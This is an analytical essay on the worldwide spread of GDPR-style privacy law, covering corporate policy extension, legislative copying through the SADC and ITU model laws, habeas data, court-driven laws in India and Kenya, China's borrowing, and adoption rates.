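Companies separated European users from others in several ways. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites in May 2018 and left its American policy unchanged. Facebook's WhatsApp posted a new policy for Germany that described users' GDPR rights at length, while its American policy stayed the same until January 2020. Pinterest published one text for everyone but reserved several rights for users in Europe. Airbnb first offered erasure to all its users, but in January 2019 it changed the wording so that people could have all their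 data deleted only "in certain jurisdictions". This shows how easily a company can withdraw a protection when no law at home requires it.

Frankenreiter then tested the two predictions on the 70 American sites that had strengthened protection for anyone. Sites with a larger share of European visitors were not significantly more likely to treat Americans and Europeans alike. Larger sites were more likely to do so, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Dating and adult sites stood out most for treating the two groups alike. A typical dating site had an estimated 81% chance of extending the stronger protections to Americans, against 24% for an online shop with the same traffic. Dating sites can probably tell Americans and Europeans apart as easily as shops can, but their customers have more to lose from a leak.

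*Filling the Void*, by New York University law professors Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), reached what looks like the opposite result. It compared firms' policies for American and European users and found that 75% of firms used the same policy for both. The professors consider this consistent with the idea that running two standards inside one firm is expensive. NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with them, reports that the sample was 177 firms in several markets and that firms were more likely to extend the provisions that cost them less, as one would expect if c matters. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for the explanation that firms extend the GDPR because they fear a penalty if a policy written for Americans turns out to cover a European.

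### What companies do when someone asks

Companies' promises and measurements of page loads don't show what happens inside a company. Mahieu and colleagues came closer to seeing this by organising requests for access to personal data. Between 19 April and 11 May 2018, seventeen participants, nine in Canada and eight in the EU, sent 80 requests to 35 multinational airlines and social media companies. Each letter asked whether the company held data on the sender and requested a copy. It also asked where the data came from, why the company held it, who else received it and how long the company would keep it. The researchers compared the replies with those that earlier studies had obtained in 2013.

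Companies complied better than before with requests from Canadians, whom the GDPR did not generally protect. Canada's federal privacy law had not changed in the relevant respects, and the country's privacy commissioner had no power to fine, so pressure at home probably did not cause the improvement. Mahieu and colleagues argue that the threat of much larger European fines led companies to build better procedures, which they then used for everyone.

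The cost comparison makes this plausible even for very large companies, because few people ask for their data. If one user in 10,000 makes a request each year and each answer costs €50, c is half a cent per user. With 40 million users outside the EU, answering all their requests properly costs €200,000 a year. Giving them worse service would save money only if sorting the requests cost less than that.

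The test is small, however, with a median of two participants writing to each company, and companies could have improved over the five years for other reasons. European law already required the European companies in the sample to answer Canadians, so only the other companies' replies can show a Brussels Effect.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from different ideas of equal treatment. Pinterest has one policy if researchers count identical documents, but the company gave Europeans rights that it withheld from Americans. Such documents may be common. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, audited the policies of 123 large companies and found 77 that seemed to describe some practice in specific terms only in a section for residents of places such as California or the EU. A more conservative count gave 54. The companies were not a random sample, and Brackin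 presents the figures as a starting point for further research.

A company can also treat Europeans and Americans equally by giving both few protections. In Frankenreiter's hand-coded sample, 92 of the 150 American sites, or 61%, did not favour Europeans, which is not far from Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's 75%. But the 150 sites met on average only three of the nine requirements for Europeans and about one for Americans, so in many cases equal treatment meant the company had done little about the GDPR for anyone.

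The samples differ too. Mahieu and colleagues chose multinationals that already served both Canada and Europe, so they had the most reason to build a single procedure for both. Frankenreiter started from the sites Americans visit most, some of which had few European users. Most of the sites that Peukert and colleagues studied were far less popular, and the majority had no European audience.

The most important difference is the outcome measured, which explains why size had opposite effects. Removing an outside company's tracker from a page is simple, but loading it only for some visitors takes extra work, so F is high relative to a small site's audience. Smaller sites cut their connections most, as the formula predicts. By contrast, a company can limit written rights to Europeans with a sentence, so cost saving explains little about why some companies gave them to everyone.

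Reputation better explains why companies extended GDPR rights beyond Europe. Dating sites did so because privacy matters to their customers, and large companies may have done so to avoid regulation at home. Frankenreiter, in ProMarket, called the worldwide policies of Google and Facebook outliers and pointed out that Facebook announced its changes during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook users' data. Access requests are a different case because Canadian law already gave Canadians the right to see their data. The GDPR affected how well companies honoured that right, which is easier to achieve than persuading a company to grant a new one.

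Together these studies support a modest version of the Brussels Effect for privacy. Companies extended European practices to users elsewhere when the practices were part of a shared system or cost little per user, but they often limited the valuable rights to Europeans. The GDPR gave companies good reason to change, but European market power did not oblige them to apply those changes outside Europe.

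### Compliance staff

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that having an office in the EU was the strongest predictor that a firm would extend GDPR protections to Americans. Neither the cost comparison nor public reputation fits this finding. In Frankenreiter's sample, the share of European visitors predicted little. The samples are too different for a firm conclusion, but the contrast suggests that European colleagues may influence a firm's choice more than European customers do.

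Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that the rules spread through compliance staff, the lawyers and other specialists who turn legal duties into company procedures. Staff in a European office who have spent months preparing for the GDPR share templates and advice with their American colleagues, along with the view that the regulation is important. In the NYU interview, Marotta-Wurgler adds that firms without clear rules at home have to look elsewhere for guidance. An American privacy lawyer has no general federal law to work from, and the GDPR is a detailed standard that respected colleagues already use.

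The threat of fines explains why the firm hired the specialists and protects Europeans, but not why a lawyer in Chicago would recommend the same protection for customers in Ohio, unless the lawyer has come to see it as good practice. In that case, legitimacy would be spreading the rule inside a company that market leverage had first brought under it. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the elite networking that Bennett described among national officials.

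The evidence for this channel is indirect. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis observed policies and office locations but did not trace advice between lawyers. Firms with European offices may also share databases and support staff across the Atlantic, which raises F and gives them a financial reason to use one standard. A better test would compare firms with similar systems but different staff, or look at what happens to the protections when the specialists leave. If staff conviction matters, its effect should be clearest in rules that are cheap to limit to Europe, since saving money would not explain why a company extended them.

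Companies' voluntary practices may also affect whether governments legislate in ways besides the lobbying that Bradford expected. Davis sees two possibilities for the United States. Congress may pass a privacy law more easily if many firms already follow something like it, or campaigners may lose support because some of the protection they want already exists.

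## Copying by governments and the networks that carry it

Most governments with a European-style privacy law have no adequacy decision and never bargained with the EU as Japan did. But their lawyers seldom wrote these laws entirely themselves. International organisations, foreign experts and other countries' regulators supplied drafts, so many of the laws share clauses with European law or with each other.

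### How a text reaches a legislature

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc, has a model data protection law, a draft with no legal force that governments can adopt or adapt. It came out of a partnership between SADC, the EU and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. MISA, a media-freedom organisation in the region, reports that the model law informed most of the region's data protection laws.

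Chetty (2013), in *Presentation on Zimbabwe Data Protection Bill*, explained to Zimbabwean officials on behalf of the ITU how the bill was drafted. Experts researched international and regional frameworks and wrote a model law from the best practices they found. A national expert then surveyed Zimbabwe's existing laws, and the team compared these with the model law in a table to decide what the bill should contain. The ITU ran two similar missions to Zambia the same year, with training on the draft bill.

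These drafts led to laws eight years later, when the Parliament of Zambia passed the *Data Protection Act, 2021* and the Parliament of Zimbabwe passed the *Cyber and Data Protection Act, 2021*. Zimbabwe's act kept the ten-item definition of personal information from Chetty's slides, with the items in the same order, from a person's name to family correspondence. A few months later, SADC (2022) advertised for an individual consultant to modernise the model law, so one person's drafting choices may end up in the laws of several countries.

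Regulators also help each other directly. CNIL describes three networks, one for Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries (founded in 2003), one for French-speaking countries (2007) and one for the Commonwealth (2013). Each brings together one or more former colonial powers and countries they once ruled, which often inherited their legal traditions. The networks train staff and help to write laws. The French-speaking association, for example, revised Madagascar's draft law of 2014 and advised its justice ministry. The Commonwealth also has model provisions, which *Harmonising Data Protection Legislation* (Collins, 2025) considers as a basis for common rules in the Caribbean.

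Treaties spread principles more than exact wording. By 2021, eight countries outside the Council of Europe had joined Convention 108: Argentina, Cape Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay. The Council of Europe amended the convention in 2001 to match the EU directive and again in 2018 to include parts of the GDPR, so a government that adopts the amendments also adopts much of EU data protection law. Trade treaties can go further. The EU's 2008 agreement with a group of Caribbean states obliged them to set up national data protection frameworks. That is market leverage, even if the governments then took their wording from a friendly regulator.

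### Emulation and learning

*The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) separates learning from emulation by whether governments copy a law because of its results, including its cost, its political and economic effects and its effect on privacy. The spread of European rules is some evidence that the rules work if governments learned, but it shows only that the rules are popular if governments emulated.

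To show learning, a researcher would need evidence that officials had examined a foreign law's effects, such as complaints, compliance costs, court cases or fines. Drafters who had learned would probably drop or amend provisions that had worked badly, and some governments would wait for results before acting. Signs of emulation include clauses that copy another text's peculiarities for no local reason, adoption soon after the original, and little discussion of results.

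References to foreign law are weaker evidence. Zhang (2025), in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, treats explicit references to foreign models in policy debates, and government-sponsored comparative studies, as signs of learning. But a government that copies for prestige also has reason to mention its model, and officials can compare the wording of statutes without asking whether the statutes worked. Since records of private deliberation are hard to obtain, researchers often have to rely on the wording and dates of laws.

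### Comparing the texts of 148 laws

McNicholas, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, and Crum, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared data protection laws statistically. Their study appears to be public only as slides from an October 2024 talk. The slides give results but don't fully explain the method, including how the researchers handled translation, so the numbers need more caution than those in a published paper.

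Their two main measures both compare the short sequences of words, or phrases, in a pair of laws. If X and Y are the sets of phrases in the two laws, then

Jaccard distance = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

Suppose each law has 1,000 different phrases and they share 400. Together they have 1,600, so the distance is 1 − 400/1,600 = 0.75. Cosine distance also takes account of how often each phrase occurs. If A and B are the lists of phrase counts for the two laws, then

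Cosine distance = 1 − (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

If two laws contain the same two phrases, one with counts of three and four and the other with counts of four and three, their Jaccard distance is 0 because the phrases are the same. Their cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 because the counts differ. On both measures, a distance of 1 means the laws share no phrases.

To give these numbers a meaning, McNicholas and Crum measured pairs of laws whose relationship historians already know.

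| Pair | Relationship | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act 1956 and Britain's of 1948 | Known copy | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 | Known influence | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | Known influence | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| Italian and US rules on hearsay evidence, 1988 | Known influence | 0.921 | 0.710 |
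| US and German tax rules on charities | Unrelated | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | | 0.752 | 0.386 |

The average pair of data protection laws is therefore about as close as the first US copyright act was to the British statute that influenced it. Very close pairs are less common. About 14% of pairs had a Jaccard distance below 0.69, and 1.4% had a cosine distance below 0.2. If the researchers compared all 148 laws with one another, those shares are roughly 1,500 and 150 of almost 11,000 pairs. Still, McNicholas and Crum found that there were more near-direct copies than at any earlier point in the history of data protection law.

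Comparing wording can miss cases where a government borrowed an idea but wrote its own text. Italy's hearsay rules, for example, have an acknowledged American influence, yet their Jaccard distance from the US rules is almost the same as that of the unrelated tax laws.

McNicholas and Crum also found that laws tend to cluster by region, and that this is more common than direct copying of the EU directive or the GDPR. But the regional texts also have European influences. The EU was a partner in the project behind SADC's model law, and McNicholas and Crum describe what is spreading as a simplified EU-style template. Their finding is therefore better evidence of how European rules spread than of where the rules began.

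### How long governments waited

The four most similar pairs of data protection laws were on average 3.5 years apart. McNicholas and Crum compared them with 20 gaming compacts, which are agreements between US states and Native American tribes about casinos. The four most similar pairs of compacts were 8.75 years apart by the cosine measure and 8.5 by the Jaccard measure. Adoption of data protection laws also rarely paused, with 13.5% of the time spent in what the researchers call stasis periods, against 75.7% for gaming compacts and 52% for patient-classification systems.

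Researchers have concluded that emulation drives many new adoptions of privacy laws. The results of a privacy law take years to appear. The GDPR did not apply until two years after its adoption, and substantial court rulings and fines took longer. A second government also needs time to draft its own bill, so if it adopts a law 3.5 years after the first government did, it has few results to learn from.

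This is reasonable, but the 3.5-year figure comes from only four pairs, and a single unusual pair could change it a lot. It describes the closest copies, not a typical adoption. The comparison is also uneven, because the top four of almost 11,000 pairs are a much more extreme selection than the top four of the 190 pairs that 20 compacts can form.

Two laws can also resemble each other because both governments used the same third text. Zambia and Zimbabwe worked with the same international project in 2013. Although they later passed their laws in the same year, each government had eight years to study what others were doing. An outside event, such as the adoption of the GDPR or a trade treaty, can also prompt several countries to act at about the same time.

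A government that copied a neighbour's wording may still have learned from Europe. By the time most of these governments legislated, European countries had decades of experience with data protection. A ministry could study that record, decide that the approach worked, and save time by using the nearest good draft. *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia* (Corning, 2024) gives learning and the growing use of digital technology at home a larger role than the Brussels Effect alone would suggest. The short gaps between neighbours' laws make it unlikely that governments studied each other's results, but they may have studied Europe's.

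### One clause in three countries

European-style privacy laws list the grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. McNicholas and Crum set out these lists for several countries. The table compares three of these lists with the GDPR's and includes additions from the Zimbabwean act and DLA Piper's guide *Data Protection in Zambia*.

| Ground | GDPR | Barbados | Zambia | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
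| Consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and an adult's consent can be implied |
| Performing a contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal obligation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting vital interests, such as someone's life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public interest or official authority | Yes | Administering justice; functions that the law confers | Yes | Yes |
| Legitimate interests of the organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
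| Other | | | Data the person has made public | Evidence of an offence |

Zambia's list of lawful grounds for processing personal data is close to the GDPR's, down to a warning about the interests of children. Zimbabwe's has no contract ground, so a shop that needs a customer's address to deliver an order must rely on consent or on its legitimate interests. It also has an unusual ground for evidence of an offence. Both differences come from the SADC model law, which this part of the act follows almost word for word. Leaving out the contract ground has no obvious local purpose, so it is good evidence of emulation. Zimbabwe did add the provision on implied consent, which takes it further from the GDPR.

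Barbados seems to have drawn on another source. Its law permits data processing for administering justice and for functions conferred by law, as Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 did. Antigua and Barbuda has almost the same list of grounds but omits legitimate interests. This similarity fits the regional clustering that McNicholas and Crum found, but the neighbours Zambia and Zimbabwe worked with the same project and still enacted different texts.

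### Japan and Singapore

Zhang studied Japan and Singapore, two wealthy countries whose officials had the resources to write their own laws. She checked their rules against 28 types of provision and counted those that each country had newly taken from Europe. Japan had adopted three by 2005, twelve more by 2016 and two more by 2022. Singapore adopted four in a voluntary code of 2002, three more in its 2012 act and two more by 2022.

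Zhang identifies the main channel in Japan as socialisation, in which officials absorb norms through long contact with foreign colleagues. The Japanese lawyer Masao Horibe sat on the expert group that drafted the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He was later a key drafter of Japan's privacy law and chaired its regulator, and he acknowledged that Japan had drawn on European rules. But Zhang also counts diplomatic and trade talks as socialisation. Japan's busiest period of adoption continued into those talks, which eventually led to its adequacy bargain, so the effects of contact and leverage are hard to separate. Horibe's career is better evidence for socialisation because his contact with European ideas began decades earlier.

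She attributes Singapore's 2012 privacy act to competition. Hong Kong had passed a privacy law in 1996, and in 2002 a Singaporean advisory committee warned that an earlier e-commerce code had not addressed the EU's limits on data transfers, which could put the country's businesses at a disadvantage. One stated aim of the 2012 act was to strengthen Singapore's position as a "trusted business hub". Much of this is indirect market leverage, since Singapore wanted to keep trade that European rules might otherwise send to a rival. It adopted the parts of those rules it thought it needed to keep that trade and left out much of the rest.

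### Belief in the rule or a search for status

A government can copy a rule because it respects the rule or because copying it brings standing. Nigeria went unusually far in treating European rules as an authority. *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order in Africa*, by Boshe and Goberna Caride, describes an implementing regulation that gave the GDPR and European court rulings on it "persuasive effect" where Nigeria's data protection rules had gaps. A Nigerian judge could use the European law as a guide in those cases without having to follow it.

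Nigeria's data protection regulation predates its federal data protection act of 2023. The regulation accepted European interpretations as a guide, including future ones that Nigeria would have no part in making. Convenience was probably one reason, since a new regulator gained a large body of case law without having to develop its own. But the drafters would hardly have chosen European judges as a guide without trusting their judgement.

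Mauritius's data protection office showed more concern for appearances, reporting in 2018 that it promoted respect for the GDPR to protect the country's reputation as "a safe and democratic country". As in China's case, copying for reputation still depends on legitimacy, because it works only if others, such as investors, donors or foreign officials, respect the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively conclude that most countries that enacted European privacy law did so because of the attraction of the European blueprint, and "attraction" covers both motives.

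The two motives lead to different behaviour after a government copies a law. A government that wants status has most reason to invest in what foreigners can easily see, such as the statute and the name of an authority, and less reason to pay for enforcement. It would also be quicker to change its law if another model became more prestigious or the EU loosened its own rules. A close copy could come from either motive. McNicholas and Crum expect the closest copies to come from countries under economic pressure, and expect those laws to work worse than laws adopted as best practice, but they have not yet tested this prediction.

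Zimbabwe's law fits neither motive neatly, because the government kept much of the imported text but used it for a purpose of its own. In 2013 Chetty gave the promotion of trade and investment and the protection of individuals as reasons for the bill, and the draft would have established an independent authority. In 2021 the Parliament of Zimbabwe gave that role to the existing telecommunications regulator and made greater cyber security the act's stated object. According to Mutiro, the country has not been invited to join the modernised Convention 108 and has not ratified the African Union's data protection treaty.

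## Local demand and the reshaping of the European model

Zimbabwe's government adapted an imported draft to its own purpose. In other countries, victims of surveillance, judges or opponents of a state project first pressed for a law, and lawmakers then looked abroad for wording.

### Habeas data

From the 1960s to the 1980s, military governments in several Latin American countries kept secret files on citizens and imprisoned, tortured and killed opponents. Habeas data, roughly "you should have the data", is a right to go to court to see such a file and have it corrected. The name imitates habeas corpus, the much older legal action that makes a government justify holding a prisoner.

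Guatemala's 1985 constitution gave everyone the right to know what information state records contained about them and how the state used it, and to have errors corrected, according to RTI Rating, a site that scores access-to-information laws. It also banned records of political affiliation, except those kept by electoral authorities and parties. Brazil's 1988 constitution introduced the name "habeas data" and a special court action. *Habeas Data* (Gonzalez, 2015) describes it as a reaction to the dictatorship's secretive and arbitrary use of personal data. The action covered government databases and others "of a public nature", so it could reach some private ones, although another clause allowed secrecy for state security.

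Colombia followed in 1991, Paraguay in 1992, Peru in 1993 and Argentina in 1994. Paraguay's version let people ask why an organisation held their data and have false or harmful entries destroyed. In *Habeas Data vs the European Data Protection Directive*, Guadamuz (2001) took this as a sign that Paraguay's drafters had done research as well as copying their neighbour. Remolina Angarita's *Latin America and protection of personal data* found that 70% of the 20 Latin American countries it surveyed had constitutional provisions on personal data by the end of 2012.

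People used the right against the state. In Paraguay they used it to open the records of an old police station, which revealed atrocities committed there. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled that the right also belonged to the families of the dead, so relatives of people the military had "disappeared" could ask for police and military files. In Peru it became a general freedom-of-information tool, and one petitioner asked about former president Alberto Fujimori's travel expenses.

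Europe still influenced habeas data. Brazil's drafters drew on the Portuguese and Spanish constitutions, a French law of 1978, German court rulings and American freedom-of-information law. Guadamuz calls Convention 108 the direct predecessor of habeas data, but he also found that no European country had a court action like Brazil's. Market leverage is an unlikely cause, because the 1995 Directive's limits on data transfers did not yet exist.

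Under habeas data, a person must suspect that a file exists and go to court alone, and no agency inspects databases on the public's behalf. Guadamuz concluded that habeas data by itself would not meet the EU's adequacy standard, partly because no version restricted transfers to other countries. Argentina kept the constitutional right and in 2000 added a European-style law, with duties to register and secure databases and a ban on transfers to countries without data protection rules. The Commission found the country adequate in 2003. Argentina's right to see one's file came from its own history, and it later added the rules that Europe required for trade.

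### Court cases in India and Kenya

India's only provisions on personal data were two narrow ones in its Information Technology Act when K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity system. Government lawyers argued that the constitution did not guarantee a right to privacy. In August 2017 nine Supreme Court judges unanimously ruled that it did.

Parliament took six years to respond. A government committee drafted a bill in 2018, ministers introduced a version in 2019 and withdrew it in 2022, and a shorter one became law in August 2023. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025. *The practicalities of implementing India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (Singh, Inuganti and Sahay, 2026) reports that organisations need not meet the main duties until May 2027, almost ten years after the judgment.

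One part of the act, a much-resisted amendment to the Right to Information Act, took effect immediately (The Hindu, 2025). The Right to Information Act lets citizens request government records. Officials could previously withhold personal information only if it had no bearing on public activity or if releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, and even then they had to consider the public interest. Now they can treat all personal information as exempt, though a separate clause still allows them to release exempt records when the public interest outweighs the harm.

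Transparency campaigners and journalists have asked the Supreme Court to strike the amendment down. In February 2026 the court declined to suspend it and sent the case to a larger bench, according to Chambers and Partners' *Supreme Court set to adjudicate validity of India's Digital Personal Data Protection*. The case was still pending in August. The judgment protected citizens against the state, but the government then wrote a law that gives itself wide exemptions. Local demand therefore explains why India legislated, but it explains much less of what the act contains.

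In Kenya, European pressure and domestic fears both came up in court. In 2018 a judge suspended parts of a new cybercrime law after the Bloggers Association of Kenya challenged it. Boshe and Goberna Caride quote an argument from the case that the suspension left Kenyans unable to protect European data as the GDPR required. It relied on the exaggerated claim that the regulation covered every enterprise doing business with Europe, but a mistaken fear of losing trade can still affect legislation.

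Domestic pressure for a data protection law in Kenya came from opposition to a new identity database. In early 2019 the government began registering the whole population under an amendment that allowed it to collect DNA and home coordinates. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers, sued alongside other groups, partly because Kenya had no data protection law. In April the High Court barred the collection of DNA and home coordinates while it heard the case, and in November Parliament passed the Data Protection Act. In January 2020 the court allowed the project to continue only if the government first created a comprehensive legal framework.

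Kenya's Data Protection Act resembles the GDPR in structure and in much of its content, and the EU had supported the bill. Kenyan litigants then used the act in court against their own government. In October 2021 the High Court stopped the rollout of new identity cards because officials had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, a requirement Kenya had taken from the GDPR. An earlier lawsuit may have hurried the act through Parliament, but a bill was already in progress and ministers also wanted European business, so the order of events doesn't establish which pressure mattered more.

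### China's use of the GDPR

China's government tried several other kinds of law before it turned to the GDPR. For about two decades, Chinese people could sue over a breach of privacy only if it damaged their reputation. Legislators later made the illegal sale of personal information a crime, added consent rules to consumer law, and put some data rights into the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. Legal scholars also drafted three general privacy bills between 2005 and 2019, at least two of them clearly influenced by European law. The table draws on Li and Chen's comparison of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 with the GDPR.

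| Subject | What China took | What China changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The law covers foreign companies that serve people in the country or analyse their behaviour | Other laws and regulations can add further cases |
| Individual rights | People can see, correct, delete and move their data, and withdraw consent | The provisions are brief, and data protection is a legal interest, not a fundamental right |
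| Company duties | Data protection officers, impact assessments and breach notices | Little |
| Keeping data | Organisations may not keep data longer than necessary | Any administrative regulation can allow longer |
| Supervision | | Government departments enforce the law in place of an independent authority |
| Transfers abroad | Companies can use standard contracts or certification | The regulator can also require a security assessment, and a person's consent is never enough alone |

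The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also an office of the Communist Party. Other departments share enforcement, including the industry ministry, which inspects mobile apps.

Li and Chen compare the borrowing to a gravity assist, in which a spacecraft gains speed from a planet's pull and continues to a different destination. On this view, the GDPR helped Chinese lawmakers move faster toward their own goal of "cyber sovereignty", meaning state control over the country's networks and data. They note that none of the borrowed parts conflicts with that goal, whereas an independent regulator might have. Their evidence that China will enforce the law differently from Europe includes the record fine of about $1.2 billion on the ride-hailing company Didi in 2022, which rested only partly on the new law.

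Chinese people can still use the law against companies. In 2022, for example, a court in Guangzhou clarified the right of access in a case against the online retailer Vipshop. Actions against public bodies are rare.

Li and Chen had to infer much of the lawmakers' purpose from the text of the law, because China publishes little of its legislative debate. Their theory is also hard to test, because it can explain both strict and relaxed rules as serving the state. In March 2024 China relaxed its rules on sending data abroad, which brought them somewhat closer to Europe's, and Li and Chen attribute the change to economic recovery and diplomacy. A clearer test would be whether Chinese courts enforce the law against a ministry whose interests it harms.

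### What exemptions for the state do

European law also exempts the state from some rules. The GDPR lets member states restrict people's rights for purposes such as national security and criminal investigation, and a separate directive governs police data. But the restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, and independent regulators and judges can check that they are. A government that copies the exemptions without those checks has much more freedom to restrict people's rights, even if its law is worded similarly.

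Suppose a woman suspects that the police keep a file on her. In the EU, the police may refuse to show it to her, but she can ask the data protection authority to check whether they hold it lawfully. In India, the central government can exempt an agency from its data protection act by notification, on grounds such as security or public order, and an exempt agency does not have to answer her. In China, the data protection law does apply to state bodies, on terms that Li and Chen consider fairly close to the GDPR's, but the body she would complain to belongs to the same government as the police.

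Exemptions matter more when the state can also collect data from companies. The Tribune's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act and DPDP Rules challenged in Supreme Court* reports that the Indian petitioners also object to the government's power to demand information from any organisation that handles personal data. If the government passes that information to an exempt agency, the person it concerns may never learn what happened to it. *India* (2026), a statement from the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, raises the related concern that officials could use privacy as a pretext to avoid scrutiny.

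A strong domestic right can block an exemption in an imported law. Boshe and Goberna Caride describe a ruling in which the Constitutional Court of the Dominican Republic found a European-style data protection law unconstitutional because it restricted people's rights over intelligence agencies' databases. The country's constitution guaranteed the right of habeas data against those agencies too.

### Whether European-style law suits communal societies

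Boshe and Goberna Caride also discuss whether a law about individuals' control of data suits societies that give more weight to family and community. The African Union's human rights charter contains no right to privacy, and it calls for people to exercise their rights with regard for others, collective security and the common interest. The union's 2014 Malabo Convention on cyber security and data protection similarly requires governments to protect individuals' data while recognising the prerogatives of the state, the rights of local communities and the purposes of businesses. It also favours mediation over litigation. Boshe and Goberna Caride found that no national law in the region had adopted this balance, and they conclude that other regions should not simply copy the GDPR.

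The Tanzanian legal scholar Alex Makulilo has replied that individualism is growing in Africa as globalisation mixes cultures. That may be true, but it does not show that the laws suit people now. A stronger reply is that almost every African constitution already protects privacy, even though the regional charter does not.

Governments have also adapted the model. Eswatini's law provides for class actions, as the SADC model law recommends. In Algeria, Mauritania, Rwanda and Tunisia, relatives can inherit rights over a person's data, whereas the GDPR does not cover the dead. Kenya's regulator has drawn up a procedure for settling complaints by mediation. These changes suggest that the European model can accommodate some communal values.

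Some local changes do not serve the community, however. Algeria, Egypt and Mauritania left transparency out of their basic principles, and Boshe and Goberna Caride wonder about the motive. The Malabo Convention protects the state's prerogatives as well as the community's rights, so a government could appeal to communal values to excuse its own surveillance. In Kenya, a minority community defended itself against the state by relying on its members' individual rights, which suggests that individual and communal interests need not conflict.

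### The charge of regulatory imperialism

ITIF, whose supporters include large technology companies, objects on economic grounds. Its Center for Data Innovation calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries accept costly laws to keep access to Europe and often get no adequacy decision in return. Its examples are India, Kenya, South Africa and Brazil, though Brazil has since received an adequacy decision.

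The argument about cost concerns both regulators and companies. Kenya's data protection office had only about a quarter of the resources its strategic plan required. Egypt passed its data protection law in 2020 and had still not set up an authority two years later. Small companies, which provide most jobs in poorer countries, find compliance harder than large ones do. ITIF cites an estimate that the GDPR cut European companies' profits by 8.1% on average. It adds that foreign companies can gain from the new rules. By 2021, 17 Western companies were selling privacy technology in Brazil, compared with four Brazilian ones.

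Some of this evidence is weak. ITIF says data restrictions reduced output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. But most of South Africa's privacy law took effect only in 2020 and Indonesia passed its law in 2022, so copying the GDPR cannot have caused those reductions. ITIF also blames the GDPR for rules that make companies store data locally. The GDPR's export limits do not require storage in Europe, and Boshe and Goberna Caride list the local-storage rules of Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa as departures from the GDPR. The profit estimate comes from Europe and may not carry over to Kenya or India.

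The word "imperialism" also implies that the demand for these laws came from abroad. That poorly describes habeas data and India's act, which followed a ruling by India's own Supreme Court. It fits better where a government passed a law mainly for trade, though even there the government could choose what to enforce. ITIF's point about capacity is more persuasive. A country that copies the GDPR takes on dozens of duties that need expert supervision, and it may be able to supervise only a few of them.

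### Which provisions survive

After a government adopts a European-style law, the provisions most likely to matter are those that someone in the country wants and can enforce. In Kenya, the requirement for impact assessments mattered because campaigners were already in court and could use it to challenge the country's identity cards.

Brazil's Supreme Court went further than the imported text. In 2020, before the country's data protection law had taken effect, the court suspended an emergency measure that would have made phone companies give their customers' details to the national statistics agency, and recognised data protection as a fundamental right separate from privacy. Congress wrote that right into the constitution in 2022, so an ordinary law can no longer remove it. China's courts have no comparable constitutional right to rely on, and the state decides how far the borrowed rights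 extend.

Local demand can also come from governments. India's ministers brought the limit on information requests into force immediately but gave companies another 18 months to prepare for their duties to citizens. Neither European pressure nor the 2017 judgment required them to act in that order.

Businesses that want to move data abroad can have a similar effect. In 2022 Cape Verde's data protection authority issued more than 1,300 authorisations for international transfers and no fines. ITIF presents this as waste, but it also shows which part of the law companies used. They needed the authorisations, while the authority had a small budget and little reason to spend it on punishing anyone.

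## How much of the spread each cause explains

Trade pressure, copying and domestic campaigns have each produced privacy laws, sometimes in the same country. Comparing when all the countries legislated and what they received in return helps show how often each cause mattered.

### The pace

Greenleaf's 172 countries passed their first data privacy laws at an average rate of 3.3 a year between Sweden's in 1973 and March 2025. The rate since 2020 has been 5.4 a year, which is lower than in the 2010s. Greenleaf and Cottier (2020), in *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, counted 62 new countries in that decade, or about six a year.

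The slowdown is partly because fewer countries are left without a law. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a jurisdiction without a law would pass one in a given year. The estimates assume 240 jurisdictions throughout, the number in the IAPP's latest directory.

| Period | New countries | Running total | Yearly chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 10 | 0.4% |
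| 1980s | 10 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 1990s | 20 | 40 | 1% |
| 2000s | 40 | 80 | 2% |
| 2010s | 62 | 142 | 5% |
| 2020 to March 2025 | 30 | 172 | 7% |

The estimate is crude, but it rises in every period after the 1980s, and assuming 200 jurisdictions makes the recent rise steeper. The remaining countries do not seem to be resisting. In 2023 Greenleaf found 36 UN members with neither a law nor a bill, nine of them Pacific island states, and saw no principled opposition uniting the 36. *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (Swift, 2023) reports his view that the GDPR was generally the biggest single influence on new and revised laws.

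The number of countries with data privacy laws reached 10 in 1981, 50 in 2002 and 100 in 2012, according to the yearly entries in *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (Greenleaf, 2015). These dates, which are 8, 29 and 39 years after Sweden's law, will be useful for later comparison with AI laws. They could be off by a year or two, because Greenleaf adds older laws as he finds them. His earlier paper, *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2013), named Kazakhstan and South Africa as the 100th and 101st countries, both in 2013.

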